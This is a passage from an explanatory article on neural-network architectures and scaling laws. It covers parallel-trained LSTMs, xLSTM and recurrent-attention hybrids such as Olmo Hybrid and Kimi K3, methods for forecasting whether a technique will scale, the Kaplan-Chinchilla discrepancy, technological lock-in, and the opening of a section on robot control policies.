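For the small network $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with inputs 1, −1, 0.5 and 1, a simple first guess at each $h_t$ is $\tanh(x_t)$, which leaves out the previous state.

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.762 | −0.762 | 0.462 | 0.762 |
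| After one iteration | 0.762 | −0.234 | 0.237 | 0.855 |
| After two iterations | 0.762 | −0.234 | 0.260 | 0.851 |
| Computed step by step | 0.762 | −0.234 | 0.260 | 0.851 |

Newton's method is guaranteed to reach the exact answer within as many iterations as there are tokens, but running that many would save no time. For the networks that Danieli and colleagues trained, three iterations were always enough, though they warn that anyone using a new kind of cell has to check this. The backward pass is already linear, so it needs only one scan. This procedure gave the speedup of up to 665 times over step-by-step computation. On 512 tokens, the fastest version of the LSTM layer was about 1.5 times as fast as Mamba's layer.

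To train the LSTM in parallel, Danieli and colleagues had to simplify it. In the classical cell, the derivatives of each state with respect to the previous one form a full matrix, and combining these matrices takes too much computation. They therefore replaced each recurrent matrix $R$ with one number per entry of the state, so that an entry's gates depend on its own past but not on the other entries. Feed-forward layers mix the entries afterwards. They also tied the input gate to the forget gate and put the cells into a modern transformer stack in place of attention, along with a short convolution and gated connections taken from Mamba.

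ParaRNN trained models of about 7 billion parameters on the amount of text given by Chinchilla's rule. ParaGRU is a version of the GRU adapted for parallel training.

| Model | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 | 2.15 |
| ParaLSTM | 9.16 | 2.21 |
| ParaGRU | 9.19 | 2.22 |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 2.26 |

This is weak evidence that LSTMs are better than transformers, because only the recurrent models had Mamba's extra parts, and another lab's transformer might have done better. All four models scored between 23% and 27% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Guessing gives 25%, so these scores don't show which model is better.

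The result is much stronger evidence against the idea that gated recurrent networks must fall far behind transformers. Training each model took roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations. At that budget, the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small one-layer LSTMs imply that an LSTM needs thousands of times as much compute as a transformer. ParaLSTM needed no more than the transformer did. Most of the projected gap probably came from the shallow network and the old training recipe, or from extending the curves too far, rather than from the gates.

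### xLSTM at equal compute

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) used 672 training runs to measure how loss changes with scale, which a comparison of four models of one size cannot show. It compared xLSTM, here a network of mLSTM and feed-forward layers, with a transformer of the same design as Meta's Llama 2. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

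Beck and colleagues fitted power laws without a floor and got nearly equal exponents, 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer, depending on the number of tokens per parameter. At 22 tokens per parameter, close to the optimum, xLSTM's exponent was 6% lower than the transformer's. The corresponding gap in the experiment with one-layer LSTMs was 28%, although those fits did include a floor. The 6% gap might be noise. If it is real, xLSTM's loss would rise by about 3% relative to the transformer's over four orders of magnitude of compute, which could matter in the largest training runs.

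xLSTM's lead comes mostly from cheaper computation. When Beck and colleagues compared the best models for each budget, the loss of both families fell close to a single line as a function of model size. An xLSTM was therefore about as good as a transformer with the same number of parameters, but it cost less to train, because on texts of 8,192 tokens a transformer spends a good deal of compute on attention. The same budget paid for a larger xLSTM. The advantage grew as the researchers lengthened the texts from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

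On short texts, then, xLSTM's lead should mostly disappear. It should also shrink against transformers that use full attention in only some of their layers, which the study did not include. Beck and colleagues belong to the group that developed xLSTM, and they adapted the training recipe for both families from their own 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. That may have favored xLSTM, although the best transformer size for a given amount of compute grew at almost the same rate as in another group's study. Beck and colleagues measured only loss and speed. After a prompt of 16,000 tokens, their largest xLSTM produced each new token faster than their smallest transformer.

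None of this tests exact recall, which is the reason for adding attention back.

### Three recurrent layers to one of attention

The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo Hybrid as a close match to its 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, leaving three recurrent layers for every layer of full attention, and kept almost everything else the same. The hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens to reach the transformer's final MMLU score and 35% fewer to match its loss on web text. Since both models used about the same compute per token, the hybrid reduced compute by about the same percentages.

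To test how the advantage depends on scale, Merrill and colleagues trained seven sizes of each architecture, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the two-variable scaling law. When they let all the numbers in the law vary, the exponents were statistically indistinguishable. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture, the data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

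The transformer's data coefficient is only 13% larger than the hybrid's, but because loss falls slowly with data, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens to reduce its data term to the same value, since (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8. Under the less constrained fit, the hybrid's projected token saving rises from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion.

This is good evidence that the hybrid has an advantage, but much weaker evidence that the slopes are equal. A fit with a shared exponent assumes equal slopes, and the free fit was too uncertain to rule out a modest difference. At 10²² operations, the free fit predicts a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid, but the interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The 49% saving in the full training run is more convincing than this projection.

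The same experiments tested other designs. The scores below are in bits per byte of text (lower is better), for models of about 1 billion parameters on math, code and question-answering tasks.

| Design | Recurrent layers | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet | all | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 1 in 2 | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 3 in 4 | 0.669 |
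| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 7 in 8 | 0.675 |
| Mamba-2 | all | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2 with attention | 3 in 4 | 0.698 |

Parallel training is evidently not enough to match the transformer, because Mamba-2 also trains in parallel but did worse than the transformer here, even with some attention layers. The update rule also matters, and so does the rest of the recipe, since Mamba-2 did better than the transformer in the comparison by Danieli and colleagues.

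### Can expressive power save data?

Merrill and colleagues think the hybrid learns from less data because it can express more computations. Attention is good at recall, and their version of Gated DeltaNet is good at state tracking. They changed β in the update to 2β so that a step can flip the sign of what the state holds under a key. The combination can solve problems that neither part can solve alone. In one test, the models had to follow a short program that swapped pointers and then used one to look up a bit in a long list. The hybrid stayed almost perfect as the task got harder, while the transformer and the pure recurrent network got worse.

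The argument that this should help with ordinary text starts from an existing theory that language modeling consists of many small, separate tasks, some common but most rare. In this theory, a network learns a task once it has seen enough relevant tokens. Loss falls smoothly because the network learns rarer and rarer tasks, and the exponent depends only on how quickly the tasks become rarer.

Merrill and colleagues add that an architecture cannot properly express some fraction of these tasks. It can still approximate them with something like a large lookup table, but that takes more examples. To use made-up numbers, suppose a transformer cannot express 8% of the tasks and needs 100 times as many examples for each of them. With a data exponent of 0.22, its coefficient is 0.92 + 0.08 × 100^0.22 = 1.14 times that of a network that can express them all, which is close to the measured ratio of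 1.13. The exponent does not change, because the architecture doesn't affect how common the tasks are.

This would explain why a better architecture so often shifts a scaling curve without making it steeper. But one of the paper's own experiments is evidence against it. Without the doubled β, Gated DeltaNet should be less expressive, and it did much worse on the artificial tracking tasks. Yet it scaled about equally well on ordinary text, where the hybrid with 1 billion parameters scored 0.667 without the doubling and 0.669 with it. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that another benefit of Gated DeltaNet, such as more stable training, may be responsible for its scaling. The poor results for Mamba-2, which cannot do this kind of tracking, fit the theory but would also fit other explanations.

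### Who uses hybrids

Hybrids have moved from experiments to some of the largest open models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combines Mamba-2 with attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 use Gated DeltaNet. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) extended Gated DeltaNet so that different parts of the state can forget at different rates. It reported the first hybrid of this kind to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning.

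The Chinese company Moonshot then scaled up that design in Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 recurrent layers and 24 full-attention layers, almost the same ratio as in Olmo Hybrid. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous model, but credits the gain to several changes in architecture, training and data together. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, kept the 69 recurrent layers but made the 24 attention layers sparse, so that each query attends to at most 2,048 selected earlier tokens.

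*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 model releases up to September 2026. It found that developers increasingly mix different kinds of layers, though not always recurrent ones, and have not settled on one design. In its comparison of 11 of the strongest open-weight models, direct retrieval of earlier tokens was still central. Developers of the leading closed models publish too little about their architectures for outsiders to tell whether those models use recurrence.

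MiniMax, by contrast, went back from a hybrid to full attention. Its Text-01 model combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a recurrent layer whose state fades at a fixed rate. M2, a 230-billion-parameter model released in late 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier hybrid had scored as well as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that links several pieces of information. MiniMax found proxy tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them, but Sun did not trust those tests to remain reliable at still larger scales.

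Sun also blames immature software. Many recurrent layers leave a GPU waiting for data even during training, and their states are more sensitive to the low-precision numbers that can save memory and time. Merrill and colleagues had a similar problem with Olmo Hybrid, which after pretraining gave good answers only with settings that cut its speed to between half and nine tenths of the transformer's. It also did worse than Olmo 3 on hard mathematics after the same further training, perhaps because they had designed that training for the transformer.

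MiniMax's published measurements are weaker evidence about recurrence than its decision suggests, because *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with hybrids that use sliding windows, not recurrent layers. The window version matched full attention on MMLU, at 85.6 against 85.5, but scored 72 against 90 on one retrieval test with 128,000 tokens. MiniMax had converted these hybrids from a model already trained with full attention, and Sun thinks the patterns that attention learns early are hard to change later. A hybrid trained from scratch could do better. MiniMax also planned to move from full attention to sparse attention in its next model, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. Sparse attention still keeps a record of individual tokens.

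### What the recurrent layers of a hybrid do

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (June 2026), Qiao, Xu and colleagues found little sign that a hybrid's recurrent layers carry the gist of distant text while attention looks up details. They trained a transformer and six hybrids in which every other layer had full attention. Each hybrid's remaining layers used a sliding window of one of three sizes, Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet.

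Limiting the recurrent layers to about the last 2,048 tokens after training hardly affected predictions that depend on distant text, but applying the same limit to the attention layers made those predictions much worse. Even with Gated DeltaNet, which can in principle carry information over any distance, the model used little of what the recurrent layers stored about distant text.

The choice of lower-compute layer did affect how quickly full attention learned to use distant tokens. Hybrids with a window of 2,048 tokens were slowest, probably because the window already supplied most of what the model needed to predict the next token, so full attention gained little from using earlier ones. With enough training, all the hybrids performed about equally well on long texts. The slower learning with windows is another possible explanation for Olmo Hybrid's better results on long texts, since its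 recurrent layers replaced windows of 4,096 tokens.

Qiao and colleagues also found almost the same average loss for the transformer and all the hybrids, which is hard to reconcile with Olmo Hybrid's savings. With the other terms equal, Olmo Hybrid's coefficients imply a gap in loss of about 0.04 to 0.07 for a model of 100 million parameters trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens, which should have been visible. The two studies used different data and different proportions of attention. Most of Qiao and colleagues' models had at most about 100 million parameters, not counting embeddings, so Olmo Hybrid is the better guide to large models.

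### What was wrong with recurrence, and what with the LSTM

The LSTM had to be trained one time step at a time because of the form of its update. Recurrent networks with linear updates can be trained in parallel across time steps, and Newton's method makes this possible even for nonlinear cells if they are simple enough. The LSTM's form also seems to explain most of its poor scaling slope, since recurrent networks with parallel training, deep stacks and modern recipes had scaling exponents close to the transformer's. Nobody has shown that the exponents are exactly equal, and nobody has trained the classical LSTM, with its full recurrent weight matrices, at billions of parameters.

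Poor exact recall is inherent to recurrence. Merrill and colleagues tested released models on RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining details in long texts. Falcon Mamba is a purely recurrent model about the same size as the two Olmo models, and its developers trained it on a similar number of tokens, though on different text.

| RULER score by text length (tokens) | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
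|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba (recurrent only) | 68.2 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Olmo 3 (transformer) | 94.9 | 84.1 | 67.8 |
| Olmo Hybrid | 92.7 | 90.0 | 85.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, which was trained on only a third as much text, scored 28.6 at 4,000 tokens. Better update rules may raise such scores, but a fixed-size state will still limit how much the network can recall. In practice, it is enough to give a quarter of the layers access to a record that grows with the text. A recurrent network can therefore compete with a transformer on average loss per unit of compute, but the strongest recurrent designs still rely on attention for exact recall.

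## How to tell that a technique will scale before spending heavily on it

The developers of hybrid models had to choose a design before they knew how well it would work at full size, because a laboratory can rarely afford to train a very large model twice. Scaling laws can help developers estimate full-size performance by fitting a curve to results from small models and extending it.

### From small runs to a prediction

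The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train a series of small models of each design, over as wide a range of sizes and amounts of data as the pilot budget allows.
2. Tune each design separately, above all its learning rate, so that settings chosen for one do not hold back the other.
3. Fit a curve to the losses.
4. Use the curve to predict the loss of a larger model that played no part in the fit, then train that model and compare.
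5. If the prediction was good, extend the curve to the full budget. Adopt the new design only if its predicted lead is clearly larger than the likely error.

Merrill and colleagues followed most of these steps for Olmo Hybrid. They measured the loss of each of their seven model sizes after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, which gave 35 measurements per architecture. A model's loss partway through a run is normally misleading because the learning rate has not yet come down, so they lowered the learning rate to zero just before each measurement, then raised it and continued the same run. This took about half as much compute as 35 separate runs. By the rule C = 6ND, the series took about 2 × 10²¹ operations per architecture, less than 1% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter hybrid.

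They then compared the curves with three large models that they had left out of the fit:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Observed loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (transformer) | 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | 2.16 | 2.17 | 0.28% |
| Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | 5.5 trillion | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0.28% |
| Olmo 3 (transformer) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 2.05 | 2.02 | 1.69% |

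The two smaller models took about 250 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, and the 32-billion-parameter model about 1,100 times as much, so the extrapolations are impressive. But percentages of the total loss understate how much the errors matter when choosing a design. At 7 billion parameters, the hybrid's lead was about 0.03 and each prediction was off by about 0.006, which is accurate enough to pick the better design. At 32 billion, the prediction was off by 0.034, about as much as the hybrid's lead at 7 billion. Between the two transformers, the loss fell by 0.15 for about four times the compute, so an error of 0.034 is equivalent to very roughly a 1.4-fold difference in compute.

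The ranking would still be right if the hybrid's curve were off by the same amount in the same direction, but there was no 32-billion-parameter hybrid to check this. The comparison also skipped the second step, since both architectures used the same optimizer settings. Olmo 3's loss was already known, so the curve's estimate of it was not a forecast.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of GPT-4's final loss made shortly after training started, without using any partial results. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The final loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, fell almost exactly on the curve. However, the report shows this only in a graph, with no error figure and no absolute amount of compute, so outsiders can't easily judge how accurate the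 prediction was.

The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a curve to models of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They then trained five more models, using up to 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit, and the curve's largest prediction error was 0.66%.

It is less clear how small the pilot models can be. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling laws built from small models unreliable, but concludes that they hold even at a few million parameters with rigorous tuning and careful extrapolation. The choice of formula can matter a lot when there are few runs. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to the Chinchilla formula and tests both on the same collection of runs. On the most distant predictions, the new formula was only slightly more accurate when both were fitted to the full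 collection, but its error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's when both were fitted to an L-shaped subset.

### What a technique needs in order to scale

A good fit is only part of what a developer needs to know. In practice, a scalable technique has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Loss is still falling at the largest size tested | The last increase in size helps about as much as the curve predicts |
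| The technique uses available hardware efficiently | The chips stay busy as the models grow |
| The data can grow with the model | There is enough suitable data for the full budget, not just for the pilot runs |
| Training is stable | Larger runs finish without breaking down, with settings worked out on smaller ones |
| The measured quantity tracks the real goal | Models with a lower loss also do better at the task that matters |

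The classical LSTM failed the hardware condition. Data is a growing problem for language models and an immediate one for robots. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, making the best use of 100 times as much compute requires about nine times as much text. Merrill and colleagues mention hybrids trained on up to 36 trillion tokens, so increasing compute a hundredfold from there would require more than 300 trillion.

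Developers often use even more data than the formula gives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A smaller model trained for longer needs more compute to reach the same loss but less to run. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on about 840 tokens per parameter.

Stability matters because the largest run is too expensive to tune by trial and error. OpenAI gives this as the main reason it worked on making training predictable. Instability may not show up in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD, a simple method for adjusting parameters, had nearly the same scaling exponent as the standard method but was less stable. They found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD on batches of more than 128 texts.

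The last condition is the hardest to check, because people want models that write working code or answer questions correctly, and loss is only a proxy for those abilities. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains why scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. It is correct if the three wrong answers get 0.2 each, but incorrect if one of them gets 0.5. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the model will divide probability among the wrong answers, as well as how much it will give the right one.

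Forecasts of test scores can still be useful when they extrapolate less far in compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the compute used in the fit, with an average error below three percentage points. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that predictions of how often a model would solve a problem were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

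OpenAI had mixed results too. It predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most predictions were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do badly.

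### Designs that looked good when small

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) show in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* that comparing designs at only one size can be misleading. They trained more than 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, covering the transformer and about ten other designs. They trained the models first on web text, then on language tasks. The table gives scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

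| Approximate parameters | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | GLU-Transformer | Performer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 48.8 | – |
| 70 million | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.4 | 51.1 | 55.1 |
| 230 million | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 53.4 | 58.1 |
| 800 million | 78.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 52.4 | 47.8 |
| 2.8 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 | – | 58.9 |

A laboratory that tested only small models would have picked the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search. It was slightly ahead at the two smallest sizes but more than three points behind at the largest.

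Performer replaces standard attention with an approximation whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Going from 224 to 739 million parameters lowered its loss by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the transformer. MLP-Mixer replaces attention over the input with a simpler mixing of positions. Its loss curve alone would have looked acceptable, but it did poorly on the SuperGLUE benchmark. Its largest version had a loss of 1.61, the same as a transformer with a quarter of the parameters, but scored 58.9 against that transformer's 78.3.

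When Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each design's results, the ordinary transformer improved most steeply with compute, in both loss and test scores. They advised against using a design that drastically changes attention for an expensive run.

This advice was sensible for the designs tested, but it has not held up well as a general rule. Some very large hybrids, such as Kimi K3, now consist mostly of recurrent layers related to Performer's kind of attention. The experiments also trained every design with one recipe, taken largely from an earlier transformer, so some of the flat curves may reflect poor tuning. A slightly lower slope was not a good reason to reject a design. The GLU-Transformer, which adds a gate to the feed-forward layer, had a slope of 0.49 against the transformer's 0.54, yet it had the best score at the largest size, and a version of it is now standard. Its score dropped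 at 800 million parameters, which suggests that single runs are noisy and that small changes in the ranking do not mean much.

The opposite mistake is to reject a technique because its advantage is modest at small scale, as the transformer's was over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues add that some techniques might do worse than the standard method at small scale but better at large scale. A series of pilot runs can reveal such a technique by showing that it improves faster with scale, but only if the runs cover a wide enough range and researchers keep testing the technique while it still does worse.

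### How a wrong exponent misdirected spending

A laboratory that chooses the right architecture can also waste compute if its scaling law gives the wrong model size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues later found an exponent of about 0.50. With 1,000 times as much compute, the first rule calls for a model 155 times larger and the second for one 32 times larger.

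Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the learning-rate schedule and the small size of the earlier models. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that much of it came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They had left out the embeddings, the table of token vectors, which make up most of a very small model but a negligible part of a large one. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has another 4.7 million in its embeddings, while a model with 1 billion has only another 47 million. The larger model is 182 times the size of the smaller one, but leaving out the embeddings makes it appear 1,000 times as large. The best model size therefore seemed to grow faster with compute than it really did. Kaplan and colleagues also left embeddings out of the compute, which further distorted the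 comparison of small models.

To test this explanation, Pearce and Song assumed that the Chinchilla formula was correct, simulated training runs at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used, and left the embeddings out of the parameter count. This gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the formula's constants they used. They also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't. Switching between the two groups' learning-rate schedules changed the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, and in the opposite direction from what Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested. These models were tiny, so the schedule may matter more at larger sizes, but there is strong evidence that the two groups' exponents differed because of how they counted parameters.

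The last column gives a rough estimate, from the corrected Chinchilla formula, of how much compute a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have needed to reach the same predicted loss.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Compute used | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
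| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²³ |

Training these models therefore took about 1.6 to 3 times as much compute as necessary. Ho and colleagues similarly estimated that the new rule cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the frontier scale of the time. The models also took more compute to run than necessary. A model of about 46 billion parameters could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about a sixth of the compute per token.

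The small training runs of the time could hardly have revealed the problem. A formula by Gundlach and colleagues, based on the original Chinchilla constants, implies that following the older advice wasted almost no compute at 10¹⁹ operations, but reduced compute efficiency by a factor of 1.8 at 10²¹ and 7 at 10²³. Developers did not follow the advice exactly, which limited the waste. It would have called for a model of about 800 billion parameters at Gopher's compute budget.

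Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule with less compute before relying on it. They trained one model of the size they recommended and one of the size the older rule recommended, each with 10²¹ operations, and the model of their recommended size was clearly better. The test took less than 1% of the compute used to train Gopher or Chinchilla. A developer can test any scaling rule against another this way, as long as the two disagree at a size the developer has enough compute to train.

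### Why money follows a predictable curve

A reliable scaling curve removes much of the technical risk of a large investment, so a company can justify spending on chips and data centers years in advance. Research without such a curve may produce nothing, and nobody can say in advance how much money a breakthrough will need. A company that has fitted a curve can estimate how much ten times as much compute will lower the loss, then test that estimate with a pilot that costs a few percent of the final run. The curve does not predict revenue, or whether a lower loss will make the model good enough for a particular job.

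Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". He argued that they know more data and compute will give them something, but have no such assurance when they tell researchers to go and discover something.

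Money can make a design better, which then attracts more money. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that when competing technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the most efficient. Ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to reverse the outcome.

In a hypothetical example, design A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each adoption, while design B is worth 8 at first but gains 3 with each adoption. The first laboratory picks A, which makes A worth 11 to the second, and each later laboratory picks A for the same reason. After ten adoptions A is worth 20 and B is still worth 8, although B would have been worth 38 if all ten laboratories had chosen it. If the first laboratory had picked B, B would have been worth 11 to the second laboratory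 and A only 10, and everyone would have ended up with the better design. A laboratory that expects the others to choose A has another reason to choose it, which can make the problem worse.

A technology can also become more valuable as more people adopt it, because its users need to be compatible with each other. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway track gauge, which becomes more valuable as more connecting lines use it.

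Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, applies the theory to reactor design. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary ("light") water, although experts considered other designs better. Cowan attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early for submarines and developed it heavily. By the time a civilian power market appeared, light water had a large head start.

### Did transformers benefit from lock-in?

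Lock-in cannot explain why transformers won in the first place, because in 2017 the LSTM was the established design, with a 20-year head start.

Lock-in has more plausibly protected transformers since then. Gundlach and colleagues point out that another architecture might need as much tuning as transformers did. A rival has to compete with the transformer and all the tuning already done on it. Chips and software built around transformers add to the advantage. Merrill and colleagues say there is still no consensus on whether the gains from hybrids justify the cost and risk of switching.

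But this lock-in is much weaker than with reactors. A power plant runs for decades, whereas a developer regularly trains new models from scratch and can change the design each time. NVIDIA, Alibaba and Moonshot have all put hybrids into large models, which suggests that the transformer's position is not unassailable. These hybrids were relatively easy to adopt, though, because they keep attention, the feed-forward layers and much of the same software. A design that needed different chips or a completely different way of training would be harder to adopt, so its absence from today's models is not good evidence that it is worse.

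### Scaling or research

Sutskever thinks the low-risk period of scaling is ending. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". His main reason is that pretraining data is finite. He also doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. Companies have moved much of their spending to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from graded results. When Patel asked what relationship could replace the clean power law of pretraining, Sutskever did not offer one, and said the better question was whether companies were using their compute productively.

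Sutskever has a stake in this view. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, far less than the largest laboratories spend on compute. He also conceded that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining with its Gemini models.

The scaling laws partly support him. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 100 times as much compute would cut the reducible part of the loss by more than half, but only with about nine times as much training text. If that text does not exist, the forecast no longer applies, and developers need a new training method with its own scaling curve.

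Gundlach and colleagues' results are evidence against treating research and scaling as alternatives. If the most valuable techniques show their full advantage only at large scale, researchers need a lot of compute to discover them. Sutskever agrees that research needs some compute, but argues that it doesn't need the largest amount ever used. He says the original transformer took only 8 to 64 GPUs.

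## How robots are trained today, and which designs compete

Most current robot policies already use transformers, so robot learning doesn't need a better architecture the way language modeling did in 2017. It lacks an agreed counterpart to next-token prediction. Laboratories disagree about what a robot's network should predict, which data it should learn from, and how it should represent actions. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that architecture has mostly been a secondary concern in language modeling since GPT-2, and that it is becoming one in robot learning too.

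### One control cycle

A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into its next actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t),\qquad o_t=[I_t,\ \ell_t,\ q_t],\qquad A_t=[a_t,\ a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+H-1}]$$

The observation $o_t$ consists of camera images $I_t$, an instruction $\ell_t$ such as "put the cup in the sink", and the robot's joint positions $q_t$. The output $A_t$ is an action chunk, a plan for the next $H$ actions. Each action is typically a target position for the joints or the gripper.

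The robot works through the chunk at a fixed rate. A simple controller turns each target into motor commands and corrects them many times before the next target arrives. In OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the policy for a robot hand chose new targets about 12 times per second, while the controller ran about 1,000 times per second.

The networks themselves are much slower than the controllers. Kadam and Parsa collected these figures, which come from different hardware and so do not rank the models:

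| Policy | Parameters | Time to compute | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (Google) | 55 billion | 0.3 to 1 second per action | 1 to 3 |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | about 170 ms per action | about 6 |
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | 3.3 billion | 73 ms per chunk | up to 50 |
| GR00T N1 (NVIDIA) | 2.2 billion | 64 ms per chunk of 16 | 120 |
| Gemini Robotics (Google) | not published | about 250 ms, partly in the cloud | 50 |

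*Memory Without Curation* (2026) measured a planning time of 91 ms for π0.5, the successor to π0. Suppose a policy takes that long to plan 50 actions, and the robot performs 50 actions per second. If the robot waits for each plan, it pauses once a second. If it keeps moving while the network computes, it performs four or five more actions from the old plan, and may jerk when it switches to a new plan that moves differently. Real-time chunking, a method from 2025, avoids this jerk. It fixes the first five actions of the new plan to those the robot is about to perform, and the network fills in the other 45 so that the two plans join smoothly.

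### Demonstrations and simulated practice

Most robot policies learn by imitation. People steer a robot remotely through a task, and training adjusts the network to output the actions they chose. As in language modeling, the recording contains the correct output for every step. But a small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Predicting actions in chunks reduces this problem because the robot makes fewer separate decisions. At 50 actions per second, a 20-second task takes 1,000 decisions if the network predicts one action at a time, but 20 if it predicts 50 at a time. ACT, the system that introduced action chunking in 2023, learned delicate two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations each.

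Loss predicts performance less reliably in robot learning than in language modeling. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that a policy's success rate could change considerably from one stage of training to the next, and that the version with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations was often not the best. They had to run the saved versions in simulation to find out which worked.

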